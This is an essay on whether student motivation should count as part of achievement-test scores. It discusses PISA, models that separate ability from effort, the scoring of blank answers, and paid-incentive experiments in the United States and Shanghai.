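Real work requires more than knowledge, so a test based on it may also measure traits that psychologists usually consider part of personality. McClelland mentioned patience, which police officers need when people irritate them, and the habit of setting goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. He preferred to call such traits "competencies." He admitted that he was brainstorming and had no hard evidence that his proposals would work better than existing tests.

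Richard Snow, an American educational psychologist, came to a similar view through research on learning. He defined aptitude as the resources a person brings to a situation, including motivation. Lau, Roeser and Kupermintz (2002), in *On Cognitive Abilities and Motivational Processes in Students' Science Engagement and Achievement*, describe the two pathways in his theory. People retrieve what they know and apply it to the task on the performance pathway, while their motives direct and sustain the work on the commitment pathway. The girl who got 11 out of 30 had the knowledge she needed for the performance pathway, but she lost her commitment after a few questions.

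Snow believed that both pathways affect scores on achievement tests, a causal claim that people who treat low motivation as error also accept. According to Shavelson, Roeser and colleagues (2002), in *Conceptual Framework and Design of the High School Study*, Snow concluded that testers needed a new way to validate their interpretations of scores, by comparing the scores with measures of motivation as well as ability. So Snow made motivation part of aptitude, but left open whether it is part of the achievement that a science or algebra test is meant to measure.

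Blömeke, Gustafsson and Shavelson (2015), in *Beyond dichotomies*, argue that competence ultimately refers to performance in real situations, so if motivation contributes to that performance in some field, the definition of competence in that field should include it. They think researchers have to observe people doing the work before they can list what competence consists of. For medicine, they cite Epstein and Hundert's account of clinical competence, which includes the willingness and patience to use medical skills humanely. On this account, a doctor who could explain a diagnosis clearly but never bothers to is less competent than one who does, and most patients would probably agree.

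Many things contribute to performance without being part of competence. A surgeon operates better after a good night's sleep and with sharp instruments, but neither belongs in a definition of surgical competence. Blömeke and colleagues partly set a limit by describing competence as something that people can learn and improve through practice. That rules out sleep and instruments, along with some influences on low-stakes test scores, such as boredom before lunch. A lasting habit of careful work could still count as part of competence. Anyone who defends the ability-with-motivation interpretation in this way therefore has to show that a student's low effort came from something lasting.

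### The narrower, cognitive definition

Koeppen, Hartig and colleagues (2013), in *Competence Models for Assessing Individual Learning Outcomes and Evaluating Educational Processes*, define competencies as acquired cognitive dispositions needed to cope with tasks in a particular domain. Competencies differ from general intelligence because they are tied to a domain, and limiting them to cognitive dispositions excludes motivation.

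Although this seems to contradict Blömeke and colleagues, both sides can cite the same German psychologist, Franz Weinert. Trautwein (2009), in *Measuring Cognitive Competencies*, cites Weinert's 2001 work for a definition whose components include attitudes, emotions and motivations. Koeppen and colleagues cite the same work for the restriction to cognition. They explain that Weinert discussed "action competencies", which include motivation, but proposed that researchers assess the cognitive and motivational aspects separately so that they could study how the two interact. A single score that mixed ability with keenness could not be used to test, for instance, whether keen students gain more from a difficult course than equally able students who are bored.

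Restricting competence to its cognitive aspects is therefore mainly a choice about how to do research, made only partly for convenience. Trautwein lists motivation among the components of competent performance and in the next sentence limits his paper to cognitive competencies. Koeppen and colleagues likewise focus their article on the cognitive aspects, which is consistent with accepting that motivation affects what people achieve. In a call for papers, Blömeke and colleagues had used a definition of competencies as "complex ability constructs" from earlier work by Koeppen and her co-authors. They did not question it until they tried to analyze it in detail, and then they reworded it to include motivation.

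A more substantial disagreement is over whether competence is the sum of its parts. Testing knowledge and motivation separately measures each precisely, but Blömeke and colleagues worry that it underrepresents competence, because a person may have all the parts and still fail to combine them. A trainee teacher might know her physics, want to teach it and still leave a sixteen-year-old confused. In one study from a journal issue they edited, trainee physics teachers had to explain a phenomenon to a high-school student who gave each of them the same prompts. Researchers could compare the two approaches by checking whether separate scores for knowledge and motivation predict classroom success as well as a trial explanation does.

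Neither approach gives a reason to leave effort mixed into the score of a survey test, which is not a sample of real work.

### Schleicher's defence of ordinary effort

One can defend low-stakes scores without defining competence. Andreas Schleicher heads the education department of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, asked him about an experiment in which money for correct answers raised American students' scores on a PISA-like test but not those of students in Shanghai. Schleicher denied that the lack of such payments distorts international comparisons. He wrote that what counts is what people "bring to bear in a normal low-stakes environment", not the skills they would theoretically show with exceptional incentives.

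He also suggested that the reporter fly to Shanghai on United Airlines and return on China Eastern, to see what difference the staff's motivation makes. A passenger who waits an hour for a glass of water doesn't benefit from the service the crew could provide for a large enough bonus. Similarly, a country gains little from mathematics that its people could do but don't.

Sally Sadoff, one of the six researchers behind the experiment, agreed with some of this. She told The Hechinger Report that they did not want to throw out PISA, and that the gaps between countries reflect "some combination of ability and motivation". Schleicher could accept that description. They differ over how officials should read the ranking, which matters because governments often rush to copy the schools of countries at the top. If a government attributes the whole gap to missing knowledge, it may rewrite its mathematics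 curriculum when some of its students already knew the answers and didn't try.

The airline comparison has two weaknesses. A passenger watches the crew do the job itself, while readers of PISA results must infer from a two-hour test how students would behave elsewhere. Cabin crew also have wages and jobs to lose, so the stakes are higher for them than for students taking PISA. Someone who makes little effort on an anonymous test may still work hard when a customer is waiting.

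McClelland's writing can support either side. He guessed that a test of how much beer people can drink would poorly predict how much they do drink, which favours Schleicher over anyone who relies on capacity alone. But McClelland was criticising tests that set up a situation and demand a particular kind of response, as a multiple-choice survey does. He thought such tests were bad at predicting what people do spontaneously.

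Lau and colleagues found evidence that a student's effort on a test can differ from their effort in class. They gave students at a Californian high school ability tests, a motivation questionnaire and a 30-question science test, and collected their science grades. Immediately after the science test, the students reported their mood, energy, effort and use of strategies during it. They also reported their attention and participation in class and how much homework they did.

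Among the 286 students in the main analysis, measures of motivation and engagement explained a further 9% of the variance in test scores and 12% of the variance in grades, beyond what ability, parents' education, sex and race explained. But engagement with the test predicted only test scores, and engagement in class predicted only grades. The two kinds of engagement correlated at only 0.25. The measures were self-reports from one school, and students who found the test easy may have remembered being in a better mood. Even so, the results count against treating a student's effort on a test as a sample of her everyday effort.

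Schleicher's defenders could reply that trying is a habit that shows on tests and elsewhere. Sadoff's team suspected that students in Shanghai had developed a habit of trying hard on any test they were given. OECD's *How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?*, an annex to the 2018 results, offers some support for lasting differences between countries. It compares performance in the first and second hours of the test to measure how well students keep going. Across 53 countries, the drop in performance between the two hours in 2018 correlated at 0.65 with the drop in 2015, although different students sat the two tests. But the lasting difference may only be in how seriously students take tests, and showing that it extends further would require evidence about their later study and work.

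### How the OECD describes PISA

In its 2018 annex, the OECD comes close to Schleicher's interpretation. It states that PISA measures "what students actually do", not their maximum potential, in a situation where their individual performance matters only as part of their group's. The OECD presents its indicators of effort as context for comparing countries and does not propose adjusting the scores.

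Yet the same annex quotes a script that test administrators read aloud, which asks students to do "the very best you can" because their answers will influence education policy. A tester who wanted to observe ordinary effort would have no reason to ask for this. Even so, on average across OECD countries, 68% of students reported trying less hard than they would have on a test that counted towards their grades. The figure was 17% in Albania and more than 75% in Germany and Denmark.

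These reports may not be accurate. Danish students were also among the least likely to spend under five seconds on a question. The OECD suggests that some students may have drifted through the test slowly, which a time threshold would miss, or that their reports did not reflect their real effort.

PISA's scoring doesn't fully follow Schleicher's reading either. If a student leaves a run of questions unanswered at the end of a session, PISA estimates her performance as though she had never received them, whether she worked slowly or gave up. If she clicks through them at random instead, her answers count. If scores were meant to record only what students actually do, there would be no reason to excuse the blanks.

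Spain's 2018 PISA results are harder to reconcile with Schleicher's view. Some regions held important school exams earlier than usual, so that they overlapped with PISA. The OECD reported that a number of students were ill-disposed towards the PISA test as a result and "did not try their best to demonstrate their proficiency". It warned that it could not fully ensure that the Spanish data were comparable with those from earlier years. Yet if PISA measures how students perform when nothing is at stake, it measured that in these students too. Schleicher could answer that an exam season is not a normal environment, but he would then need a way to decide which conditions are normal, including for students in other countries who are bored or tired.

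Official statements of what PISA is meant to measure mostly describe what students can do. The OECD's *PISA 2018 Technical Report* refers to students' "ability to use their knowledge and skills to meet real-life challenges". *Locating the Concept of Competence in Relation to Other Concepts* quotes PISA's definition of mathematical literacy as a "capacity to formulate, employ and interpret mathematics". The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* uses the phrase "what students know and can do". The ability to meet real-life challenges is still an ability, even if, as a defender of Schleicher might point out, people meet those challenges only when they are willing to. The girl who clicked through her algebra test had more of that ability than her score suggested.

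The OECD's DeSeCo project, which set out to define key competencies, described competence as the ability to meet complex demands by drawing on psychological and social resources. The OECD counts attitudes and behaviour among these resources. Rychen and Salganik argued in 2003 that international assessments would benefit from replacing the concept of literacy with the broader concept of competence.

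The OECD counts willingness to learn as part of being a competent learner, but does not change what the PISA test score is supposed to mean. Its *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* defines competent learners as students who are both proficient and engaged. It measures proficiency with the tests and engagement with a questionnaire about curiosity, perseverance, setting goals and seeking help. On average across OECD countries, 14% of students met both sets of criteria. In Kenya, Kosovo and Morocco, more than a third of students were engaged but not proficient.

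Schleicher's reading accurately describes what produces a PISA score, and the 2018 annex supports it. The reading fits less well with what the OECD asks students to do and how it defines the construct.

### A test that leaves willingness out

If a construct includes willingness, getting everybody to try equally hard causes construct underrepresentation, which gives another argument for keeping motivation in.

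McClelland offered the driving test as a model for other tests, but it also illustrates how a test can miss differences in motivation. A learner who wants a licence will check her mirrors and keep to the speed limit while the examiner sits beside her. Her insurer wants to know how she drives alone at night when she is late. The test samples the right activity, but under conditions that make almost everyone careful. For the insurer's purposes, it therefore underrepresents safe driving, and adding a harder parking exercise would not help.

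The argument works only for someone who already includes willingness in the construct. Even then, keeping the girl's rapid guesses would not make the algebra test a good measure of that broader construct. A tester would need to observe students on several occasions when they ordinarily decide whether to bother. An insurer can record months of driving, and a school could check whether students use algebra in a physics lesson without being told to. One survey before lunch samples willingness about as narrowly as a single equation samples algebra, so a low-stakes test can underrepresent the broader construct too.

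McClelland measured motivation by asking people to make up stories and scoring the stories for signs of a desire to achieve. He reported that in three samples the scores predicted who would enter entrepreneurial business occupations over the following 12 to 14 years, though they were unrelated to grades or academic test scores. He conceded that the measure was too unreliable to justify choosing one applicant over another. His results suggest that a motive can matter in later life even if it has little bearing on scores on tests of academic ability.

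### One score for two causes

Even if motivation is part of what a test should measure, a single total can hide whether a low score comes from lack of knowledge or lack of effort. Suppose, ignoring lucky guesses, that a student's score is the share of the material she knows multiplied by the share of the test on which she tries. A student who knows 80% of the material and tries on half the test scores 40%, as does a student who knows 40% and tries throughout. Their school can't tell from the total that the first student needs a reason to try and the second needs teaching.

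Blömeke and colleagues treat it as an open question whether strength in one part of competence can make up for weakness in another, or whether people need a minimum of each. In this invented model, a student who never tries scores zero however much she knows, so knowledge cannot make up for a complete lack of effort. But if two students both have some knowledge and make some effort, they can still get the same score, one because she knows more and the other because she tries harder.

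A total may also reveal very little about motivation. In the earlier example, where a score was the sum of ability, motivation and error, the covariance of the score with motivation is 10 + 5 = 15, and the squared correlation is

15² ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.23.

The figure for ability was 0.80. These scores mostly reflect ability, even if the tester says they measure both ability and motivation.

Some decisions depend on how well a person performs, not on why. An employer who gives applicants a trial shift can choose between them without knowing how much of each result came from skill and how much from effort, provided that the shift resembles the job. Blömeke and colleagues make a similar point about selection, where employers care about what candidates show in situations relevant to the job, not how they came to be able to do it. Educators want to develop competence, so they need to know which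 part of it is missing, and a total score may not be enough for them.

McClelland did not want schools to rely on a total either. He proposed that testing services report a profile of each student's scholastic and non-scholastic achievements, on entry and at intervals afterwards. A college could then see where a student had most room to improve, and later check whether its teaching had made a difference.

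## The case for reporting ability and motivation separately

McClelland wanted profiles of individual students. In a 2021 article in the journal Science, Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier, three specialists in educational measurement, made a similar proposal for whole countries in PISA and surveys like it. *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), a press release from Pohl's university, Freie Universität Berlin, lists what they wanted to measure separately: accuracy (whether a student's answers are right), speed (how long she takes over each question) and response propensity (how many questions she answers in the time available). The computers that deliver the test already log response times, so this needs no extra testing.

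The team found that students in some countries tend to work carefully and get most of their answers right but leave more questions unanswered, while students in others tend to finish quickly and make more mistakes. In The Educator's *Why we shouldn't write off PISA*, the three researchers argued that test-taking effort is both a nuisance and useful information about why students score as they do.

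Reporting accuracy, speed and response propensity separately seems to suit both sides. Someone who wants scores to reflect only ability can use the accuracy figure alone, and someone who thinks effort belongs in the score can add it back. But speed and response propensity are behaviours, not motives. A student may leave a question blank because she is bored, is cautious or has no idea how to start.

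### Two countries, one test

Suppose students in Country A answer 85% of the questions and get 80% of those right, which is 68% of the whole test (0.85 × 0.80). Students in Country B answer 98% and get 72% of those right, which is 71% of the whole test.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 85% | 98% |
| Right, of those answered | 80% | 72% |
| Right, of the whole test | 68% | 71% |
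| Composite: 50% accuracy, 50% response rate | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Composite: 70% accuracy, 30% response rate | 81.5 | 79.8 |

B ranks first in a league table of total correct answers, and a minister in A might conclude that her schools teach less mathematics. If she saw ability and motivation reported separately, she would also want to know why her students leave 15% of the test blank.

The total is already a composite, because it multiplies accuracy by the response rate. Raising either by a tenth of its value raises the total by a tenth. Nobody chose that weighting on its merits; it comes from counting blanks as wrong. Pohl and her colleagues would have testers state the weights instead. If accuracy carries a share w of the weight and the response rate carries the rest, A's lead over B is

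8w − 13(1 − w) = 21w − 13,

which is positive when w is above 0.62.

The total also depends on habits that have little to do with mathematics. If every question left blank were multiple-choice with four options, and students in both countries had guessed at random, A's total would rise to 71.75% and B's to 71.06%, putting A ahead even though no one knew any more mathematics.

In their commentary *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, Pohl and von Davier (2018) objected that counting blanks as wrong treats students unequally. Slow students who run out of time lose marks for being slow, while those who rush and finish early get no adjustment, so the score means something different for each group. A composite with stated weights would at least apply the same definition to everyone.

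### Estimating the traits together

Raw percentages are a crude guide to ability, because A's students may have skipped the hardest questions, which would flatter their 80%. A joint model allows for this by using all the answers, blanks and response times at once. In a simple version, three equations describe one student facing one question:

P(right, if she answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(she answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − d)))

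ln(response time) = t − τ + chance variation

As in effort-moderated scoring, θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Her response propensity is ξ (xi), and d is higher for questions that more people leave blank. Her speed is τ (tau), and t is the logarithm of the time the question typically takes. If a question typically takes 40 seconds, a student with a speed of 0.2 typically needs 40 × exp(−0.2), or about 33 seconds.

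The model is joint because it treats ability, response propensity and speed as correlated traits and estimates the correlations along with its other parameters. The questions a student leaves blank therefore provide some information about her ability. Suppose ability and response propensity correlate at 0.46. A student one standard deviation below average in response propensity then has an expected ability 0.46 standard deviations below average before the model takes her answers into account. This starting point affects her estimated ability considerably if she has answered five questions, but only slightly if she has answered 40.

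Ulitzsch, von Davier and Pohl (2020), in *A hierarchical latent response model for inferences about examinee engagement*, came closer to measuring effort itself. They replaced response propensity with engagement, φ (phi):

P(engaged) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ − e)))

Here e is higher for questions that students find harder to engage with. An engaged student always gives an answer, and her ability and the question's difficulty determine her chance of success. A disengaged student either leaves the question blank, with probability o, or guesses, with a fixed chance g of being right. If E is the probability that she is engaged, then

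P(right answer) = E / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) + (1 − E)(1 − o)g.

This resembles effort-moderated scoring, which uses a time threshold to label each answer as considered or guessed. Here E is instead a probability that the model estimates from the pattern of answers, blanks and times, so a fast answer can still count as probably engaged.

The team applied this model to 844 Austrian students who had taken 12 mathematics questions in PISA 2015. The students left 10.4% of answers blank, but the model's estimate of disengaged attempts was higher, at 18.2%, because it also included guesses and careless written answers. Engagement and ability correlated at 0.59, so more able students tended to be more engaged, but Ulitzsch and her co-authors considered the correlation low enough to show that the two traits are different.

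### How far the rankings move

According to the Freie Universität Berlin press release, country rankings can change depending on which aspects of behaviour carry the most weight. Alexander Robitzsch, a German statistician who disagrees with the proposal, has published detailed figures for one part of it, the treatment of blanks. In *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (2021), he rescored the PISA 2018 mathematics answers of 167,092 students in 45 countries. Some methods counted blanks as wrong, some ignored them, and some used a response propensity.

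Across 11 methods of scoring blank answers, a country's best and worst ranks differed by 2.4 places on average. Singapore and Hong Kong stayed first and second under every method. Ireland moved most, between 15th and 23rd, and did best when blanks counted as wrong because its students left relatively few. Swedish students left 12.7% of answers blank, and their average rose from 492 points when blanks counted as wrong to 501 under the response-propensity model. Most of that gain came from not counting unanswered questions at the end of the test, as PISA already does.

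Nine points is small on a scale with a standard deviation of 100, but the typical standard error of a country's average was only about 2 points. The treatment of blanks changes the ranking modestly for most countries, but for a few it matters more than sampling error. Robitzsch did not vary the weight on speed, so the full proposal could shift countries' results further.

### Starting from the claim

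Pohl and von Davier suggested that testers could choose the weights of a composite by finding which ones best predict important outcomes, or by making "a validity argument". Messick had established that validity belongs to an interpretation, but he asked for so many kinds of evidence that a tester could struggle to know where to begin. Starting in the early 1990s, the American measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a method for making validity arguments.

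In Kane's argument-based validation, the tester first states how people will interpret and use the scores. She then sets out each inference from the student's answers to that interpretation and use, and defends it against plausible objections. There are usually four inferences: scoring, from the answers to a score; generalisation, from these questions on this day to similar questions on other days; extrapolation, from the test to performance elsewhere; and a final inference from there to a decision. A modest claim may need only the first two, which leaves the tester less to defend.

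Whether motivation is a source of error depends on what the score is used to infer. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether to teach simultaneous equations again to the girl who got 11 out of 30. The teacher infers missing knowledge from wrong answers, which assumes that the girl read the questions. If she answered each one in three seconds, the teacher can't make that inference. Low motivation gets in the way of the diagnosis here, and a record of the girl's effort is useful mainly as a warning about the score.

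Now suppose she is 18, and a firm that might hire her to price orders wants to know how many she would get right in an ordinary week. The difficult step is extrapolation, because her effort on the test may not carry over to a paid job. With separate measures, the firm can find out by fitting an equation to the records of people it has already hired:

predicted accuracy at work = constant + w₁ × ability + w₂ × effort on the test

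The firm can ignore test effort if w₂ turns out to be close to zero, but it has a reason to count effort if w₂ is large, whatever the test's designers thought they were measuring. A single total would have fixed the balance between ability and effort before the firm had any data.

A ministry that claims country A's schools teach mathematics better than country B's has to show that unequal effort does not explain the difference in scores. Differences in individual mood tend to average out over thousands of students, but a national tendency to make little effort on surveys does not. If the ministry claims only that A's students use more mathematics when nothing is at stake, effort is part of what it is comparing. To generalise from the results, it then has to show that the test day was typical in both countries, which was doubtful in parts of Spain in 2018.

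Kane's method leaves the ministry to choose which of these claims to make, but it makes a switch from one to the other visible. For example, a ministry that defends its scores as a record of ordinary effort and then rewrites the mathematics curriculum because of them has acted on a claim about teaching that it never defended.

### What a blank answer means

Separate reporting also requires testers to separate ability from effort, which is harder than it looks in the equations. An ability estimate corrected for effort depends on how a student would have done on questions she didn't try, which nobody observed. Akyol, Krishna and Wang estimated that a country could rise by up to 15 places in the PISA rankings if its students took the test seriously. According to Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018), they used a statistical technique to fill in the missing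 answers, so their estimate depends partly on those filled-in answers.

The second equation above, for whether a student answers, makes a strong assumption. It implies that two students with the same response propensity are equally likely to answer a question, even if one can solve it and the other can't. That is hard to believe when the question requires a written solution. Robitzsch therefore tested a more general equation, the Mislevy–Wu model, which amounts to

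P(she answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − d + kX))),

where X is 1 if she would get the question right and 0 if she wouldn't. If k is zero, this is the earlier equation. If k is very large, students answer everything they can do, so each blank hides a wrong answer and counting it as wrong is correct.

In the median country, students who could solve a question that needed a written answer had about 14 times the odds of answering it as equally willing students who couldn't (k = 2.61, and exp(2.61) ≈ 14). For multiple-choice questions, the odds were about 1.6 times as high (k = 0.48). The general model fitted best in 44 of the 45 countries. Of the two simpler approaches, counting blanks as wrong fitted better than the response-propensity model in 35 countries.

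Choosing the wrong simple approach can noticeably bias the average score. In Robitzsch's simulations with 10% of answers blank, counting blanks as wrong made the average about 0.14 standard deviations too low when the response-propensity model was true. Using that model made the average about 0.15 standard deviations too high when test takers left blank only questions they would have answered wrong.

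These results undermine the specific models that Pohl's team favoured, but they do less damage to the idea of separate reporting, since a tester could build the profile from the general model instead. But nobody observes X when a student leaves a question blank, so even the general model has to rely on assumptions there. Robitzsch thought model fit should play only a minor part in the choice. He was more worried that countries could manipulate the results by telling students to skip questions they couldn't do.

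Suppose Country B does this, and its students skip a further 18% of the questions, all of which they would have got wrong. They now answer 80% of the questions and still get 71% of the whole test right, so their accuracy rises from 72% to 88%. Readers of the full profile can see that the response rate has fallen, but the composite with 70% of its weight on accuracy rises from 79.8 to 85.7. A joint model would remove some of this gain, because it allows for the difficulty of the skipped questions and for the link between blanks and ability.

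People also leave different kinds of question blank for different reasons. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analysed a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. Whether people answered depended significantly on ability for a set of mostly mathematical questions, but only weakly for the logic and verbal ones. The tendency to respond had little connection with people's background characteristics, and the paper attributed it partly to personality.

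Despite these differences, the Austrian analysis treated every blank as disengagement. It classified 59% of attempts at one written question as disengaged. The share was higher for questions that were difficult or took a long time, as would also happen if many students had tried and given up. The average disengaged attempt lasted about 35 seconds, and the spread of times in the model implies that roughly one in six lasted more than 110 seconds. Students who spent that long on a question and left it blank had probably got stuck.

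Ulitzsch and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier model leaves out blanks that follow a serious attempt. *A model-based approach to the disentanglement and differential treatment* (Ulitzsch, Zhang and Pohl, 2024) addresses this with a model that distinguishes blanks due to disengagement from blanks left by people who tried. PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills, uses a simpler rule that treats a blank as wrong if the person spent more than five seconds on the question, and as not attempted otherwise. Robitzsch pointed out that students could learn to exploit a rule like this by skipping hard questions quickly.

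Estimates of engagement can end up measuring ability. In *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items*, a reading study, the measure of each person's engagement correlated almost perfectly with reading proficiency. The model classified many slow answers as disengaged, and the answers it classified as disengaged were correct less often than blind guessing would produce. Many of these people had probably read the question and chosen an attractive wrong option. A profile based on this model would report reading proficiency twice, once labeled as engagement.

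Even real guesses are not always correct at a fixed rate. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* cites a four-option multiple-choice test on which rapid guessers favoured the middle options. They were right 33% of the time when the answer was B and 14% when it was D. A model that assumes a single guessing rate can make this habit look like a difference in knowledge or engagement.

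Trying and giving up may not be separate processes, and *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much, Mutak and colleagues, 2026) describes both with a single one. Pohl, a co-author, is among those who propose reporting ability and motivation separately, so advocates of that proposal are still revising how they distinguish trying from giving up.

### Ability at what speed?

A student's accuracy also depends on how fast she works. Suppose a test allows an hour for 30 questions, and she spends the whole hour on the first 20. Her answers show what she can do at three minutes a question, although the test allowed two. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, argue that a timed test is meant to measure the best a person can do at the required pace. On this view, ignoring the last ten questions in scoring overestimates her ability, because she would probably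 have made more mistakes at two minutes a question.

Pohl and von Davier replied that hurrying is also a problem, since in some of their data up to 70% of the students who answered every question had finished early. They also reported that as many as 90% of unreached questions in low-stakes tests were due to people quitting rather than working slowly. *Using Response Times for Modeling Missing Responses in Large-Scale Assessments* (Ulitzsch, 2019) therefore separated quitting from slowness and treated endurance as another trait.

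Testers cannot tell from one ordinary sitting how a student's accuracy would change if she worked at a different pace. They would have to observe each student at several speeds. They can't learn this by comparing fast students with slow ones. In the Austrian data, abler students tended to work more slowly, but that doesn't show that a particular student would do better by slowing down.

Pohl and von Davier therefore proposed reporting people's ability at the speed they chose, alongside their speed and endurance. They thought this might predict later outcomes better than an estimate of a person's best, because people outside a test usually choose their own pace within a time limit. This ability score is reasonable to report, but it doesn't measure the most a student can do.

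### Who chooses the weights

Newspapers and ministers will probably still want one number for each country. Pohl and von Davier accepted this and offered their composite for that purpose. Choosing its weights by how well they predict an outcome still requires a judgment, because somebody has to choose the outcome. Endurance might matter more for finishing a degree than for passing a mathematics examination, and the best weights might differ between Korea and Brazil.

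Choosing the weights by argument brings back the original disagreement. A defender of the ability-only interpretation would give no weight to questions left blank out of indifference, while Schleicher, who wants to know what students bring to an ordinary low-stakes test, would count them. They could agree on every figure in the profile of the two example countries and still disagree about which should rank first.

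Publishing the profile lets each of them calculate a ranking and see where they differ. Robitzsch would also add the uncertainty from the choice of model to the published margin of error. On his figures, doing so would place Ireland between 15th and 23rd.

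## How much motivation changes scores

The three positions are worth arguing about only if effort changes scores appreciably. If the girl who got 11 out of 30 would have got 12 if she had tried, it would hardly matter whether testers treat her lack of effort as error, leave it in her score or report it separately. If she would have got 24, the choice could determine whether she spends a year in a remedial class.

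To measure how much motivation changes scores, researchers randomly give some test-takers an extra reason to try, usually money. The two groups should be about equally able, so any difference between their scores beyond chance comes from the incentive. Simply comparing keen students with bored ones would mix up motivation and ability, because abler students also tend to try harder.

An experiment that offers a reward compares the effort people make anyway with the effort they make for the reward, not idleness with full effort. If the reward doesn't change scores, people may have been trying already, the reward may not have interested them, or they may not have known the answers, so trying harder wouldn't have helped.

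### Paying students in two countries

*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that prompted Schleicher's defence of ordinary effort. Tenth-grade students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests. The sample included 447 students at two American high schools, a strong private boarding school and a weak public school, and 656 students at four schools in Shanghai.

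About half the students in each country learned just before they started that they could earn money. Each American in this group received an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills, and the researchers took back a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. The Shanghai students received 90 renminbi, an amount the researchers set by comparing Big Mac prices in the two countries. The researchers handed over the cash first because people tend to work harder to keep money than to gain it. The offer was a surprise, so nobody could study or get coaching for the test, and the money could only change what students did during those 25 minutes.

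Unpaid American students got 10.2 questions right on average. Payment raised this by an estimated 1.34 questions (standard error 0.34), so the true gain is probably between about 0.7 and 2.0. The estimated gain equals 0.24 standard deviations of the unpaid Americans' scores. American boys gained 1.67 questions and girls 0.97, which fits the evidence that boys try less on tests that don't count. In Shanghai, unpaid students got 20.5 questions right on average, and payment made no clear difference. The estimated effects there, a gain of 0.07 questions for boys and a loss of 0.41 for girls, were both well within the margin of error.

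An earlier working paper by Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) shows where the American gain came from. Unpaid Americans left many questions blank in the second half of the test, although there was no penalty for wrong answers. Payment raised the response rate there by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions that students got right by about 4 points, so they were not just guessing.

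Payment could raise students' scores only as far as their knowledge allowed. The published analysis divides the American students by the score predicted from their earlier exam results and background. Those with a predicted score below 10.66 gained 0.76 questions, which could easily be chance, while the others gained 2.45. The difference between these gains is also uncertain, but it makes sense. The working paper found that weaker students also attempted more questions when paid, so they may not have known the answers. This is a better fit for a model in which effort multiplies knowledge than for one in which effort adds points regardless of knowledge.

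### From 25 questions to a league table

Gneezy and his co-authors estimated that the same increase in effort would have raised the American mathematics score in PISA 2012 by 22 to 24 points, moving the country from 36th to 19th. They used the records of students who had been given the same questions in the real PISA to calculate the average PISA score for each possible pattern of right and wrong answers. Five questions, for example, give 2⁵ = 32 patterns. They then assigned each student in the experiment the average score for that student's pattern. The paid group scored 22 points higher than the unpaid group, or 24 points higher after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American students as a whole.

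PISA's scale has a standard deviation of about 100, so 24 points is again roughly 0.24 standard deviations. The simulation mostly converts the experimental result into PISA's units. This modest gain would move the United States up 17 places because many countries in the middle of the table have similar scores. The estimate assumes that students at two schools respond to money as the whole country would. It also assumes that an effect from a 25-minute test carries over to a two-hour one, though Gneezy and colleagues warned that it might not do so fully.

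The estimate also assumes that only Americans try harder. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, brings together three teams that have studied effort in PISA, including Gneezy's. Another of the teams, Zamarro, Hitt and Mendez, adjusted every country's results for effort, and the United States rose only from 35th to 32nd. They based the adjustment on how far performance falls during the test. This is an imperfect measure of effort, because students may do worse later on because they are tired or slow, as well as because they don't care. Still, an official comparing American schools with others should give this adjustment more weight than a ranking in which only one country's students are paid.

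Most of the gap with Shanghai remained. Unpaid students there got about ten more questions right than unpaid Americans, and payment narrowed that gap by 1.3 questions. Sadoff told The Hechinger Report, "We're by no means fully closing the gap." The schools do not represent their countries, so these figures do not measure the national gap.

### Why Shanghai's scores did not rise

The researchers think that students in Shanghai were already trying about as hard as they could. Paid and unpaid students there answered almost the same number of questions, even at the end of the test, which supports this view. The students also had no national reputation to defend, because they knew this was not the real PISA.

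The test may have been too easy, though, to reveal an improvement, since the average score was 20.5 out of 25. Against this, the working paper points out that the largest positive effect in Shanghai occurred at the best school, where students had the least room to improve, but that analysis had only 280 Shanghai students. A gain of 0.24 standard deviations would also have been hard to detect in Shanghai. Unpaid scores there had a standard deviation of 2.95 questions, about half the American figure, so such a gain would be only 0.7 questions. The experiment's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), puts the smallest effect that the Shanghai sample could reliably detect at about one question. The results for boys are compatible with a gain of 0.7 questions, but those for girls make one unlikely.

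Money may also be a poor way to motivate these students. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for psychological motives such as competing with others or helping them. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Money's advantage was greater among Americans and Britons than in the other four countries, including China. The students in Shanghai might therefore have been able to try harder than they did for 90 renminbi, although the study doesn't show that money fails to motivate people in China.

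According to the OECD, Baumert and Demmrich gave German students a mathematics test based on PISA in 2001. Some took it under the usual conditions, while others expected feedback on their performance, a payment that depended on it, or a grade that would count at school. Neither effort nor performance differed between the groups. This is better evidence than the Shanghai result that some students do their best on a test like PISA without any reward, because it is harder to argue that feedback, money and grades all failed to interest students than that one payment did.

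American students seem to respond more, and their gains are not limited to two high schools. The OECD also describes several studies in which they did better on questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national survey of what American students know, when they could earn money or believed that the results would affect their grades. Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto tested the effect of money on the NAEP reading assessment for twelfth-graders in 2011, and Gneezy and his co-authors list that study among the randomised experiments in which incentives raised performance.

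### The retracted estimate for IQ tests

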